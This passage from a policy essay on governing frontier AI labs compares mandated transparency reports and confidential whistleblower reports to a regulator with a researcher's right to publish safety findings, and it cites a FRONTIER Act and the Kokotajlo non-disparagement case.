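A legislature could avoid judging individual papers by requiring every frontier developer to publish the same kinds of results. The FRONTIER Act proposes audits and transparency reports, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026), which is a step in this direction. A fuller version could specify which tests to run, how to report the results and when to publish them.

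This has advantages over a publication right. No researcher has to risk a job, and null results appear along with alarming ones. Readers can compare companies, so a finding like specimen C would emerge without anyone fighting to publish it. Drafters still have to decide which tests matter, but they do so once, in public, before anyone knows which company will look bad. Kaplow's reasoning also favours fixed requirements for tests that companies run repeatedly. The weakness is that this approach can miss unexpected findings. Specimen D would appear only if someone had already required a test of monitorability, and even then the report might give the score without the cause.

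The other option is to protect reports to a regulator and let the company decide what to publish. The definition can then be broad and rather vague, because a mistaken report takes up some of an official's time but rarely exposes a company secret. Sayidali and colleagues argue that an employee who reasonably believes that a model poses a grave risk should be able to alert the government without first identifying a broken law. They point to Daniel Kokotajlo, who risked losing nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI. A safe way to report to an official would not have satisfied his wish to warn the public, but it would have given the government his information.

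A regulator could receive specimens A, D and F in full, including the details that nobody should publish. It could also warn other developers about a shared flaw, if the law allowed this and its staff understood the problem. However, other scientists could not check the evidence, and the public would depend on the regulator to act. Specimen B is also poorly suited to a regulator, since it reports a useful method rather than a danger that an official could order the company to fix.

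Both alternatives still need definitions, but mistakes in them do less harm. A publication right would mainly add unexpected findings, methods that others could adopt and the researcher's own account of the evidence. These are also the cases that the illustrative definition handles least reliably. People who think such findings are rare, or that a competent regulator would pass on the important ones, have good reason to prefer fixed disclosures and confidential reports. There is more reason to accept a definition that judges sometimes disagree about how to apply if one expects the most important dangers to be ones that nobody has listed and doubts that a regulator would recognise them.
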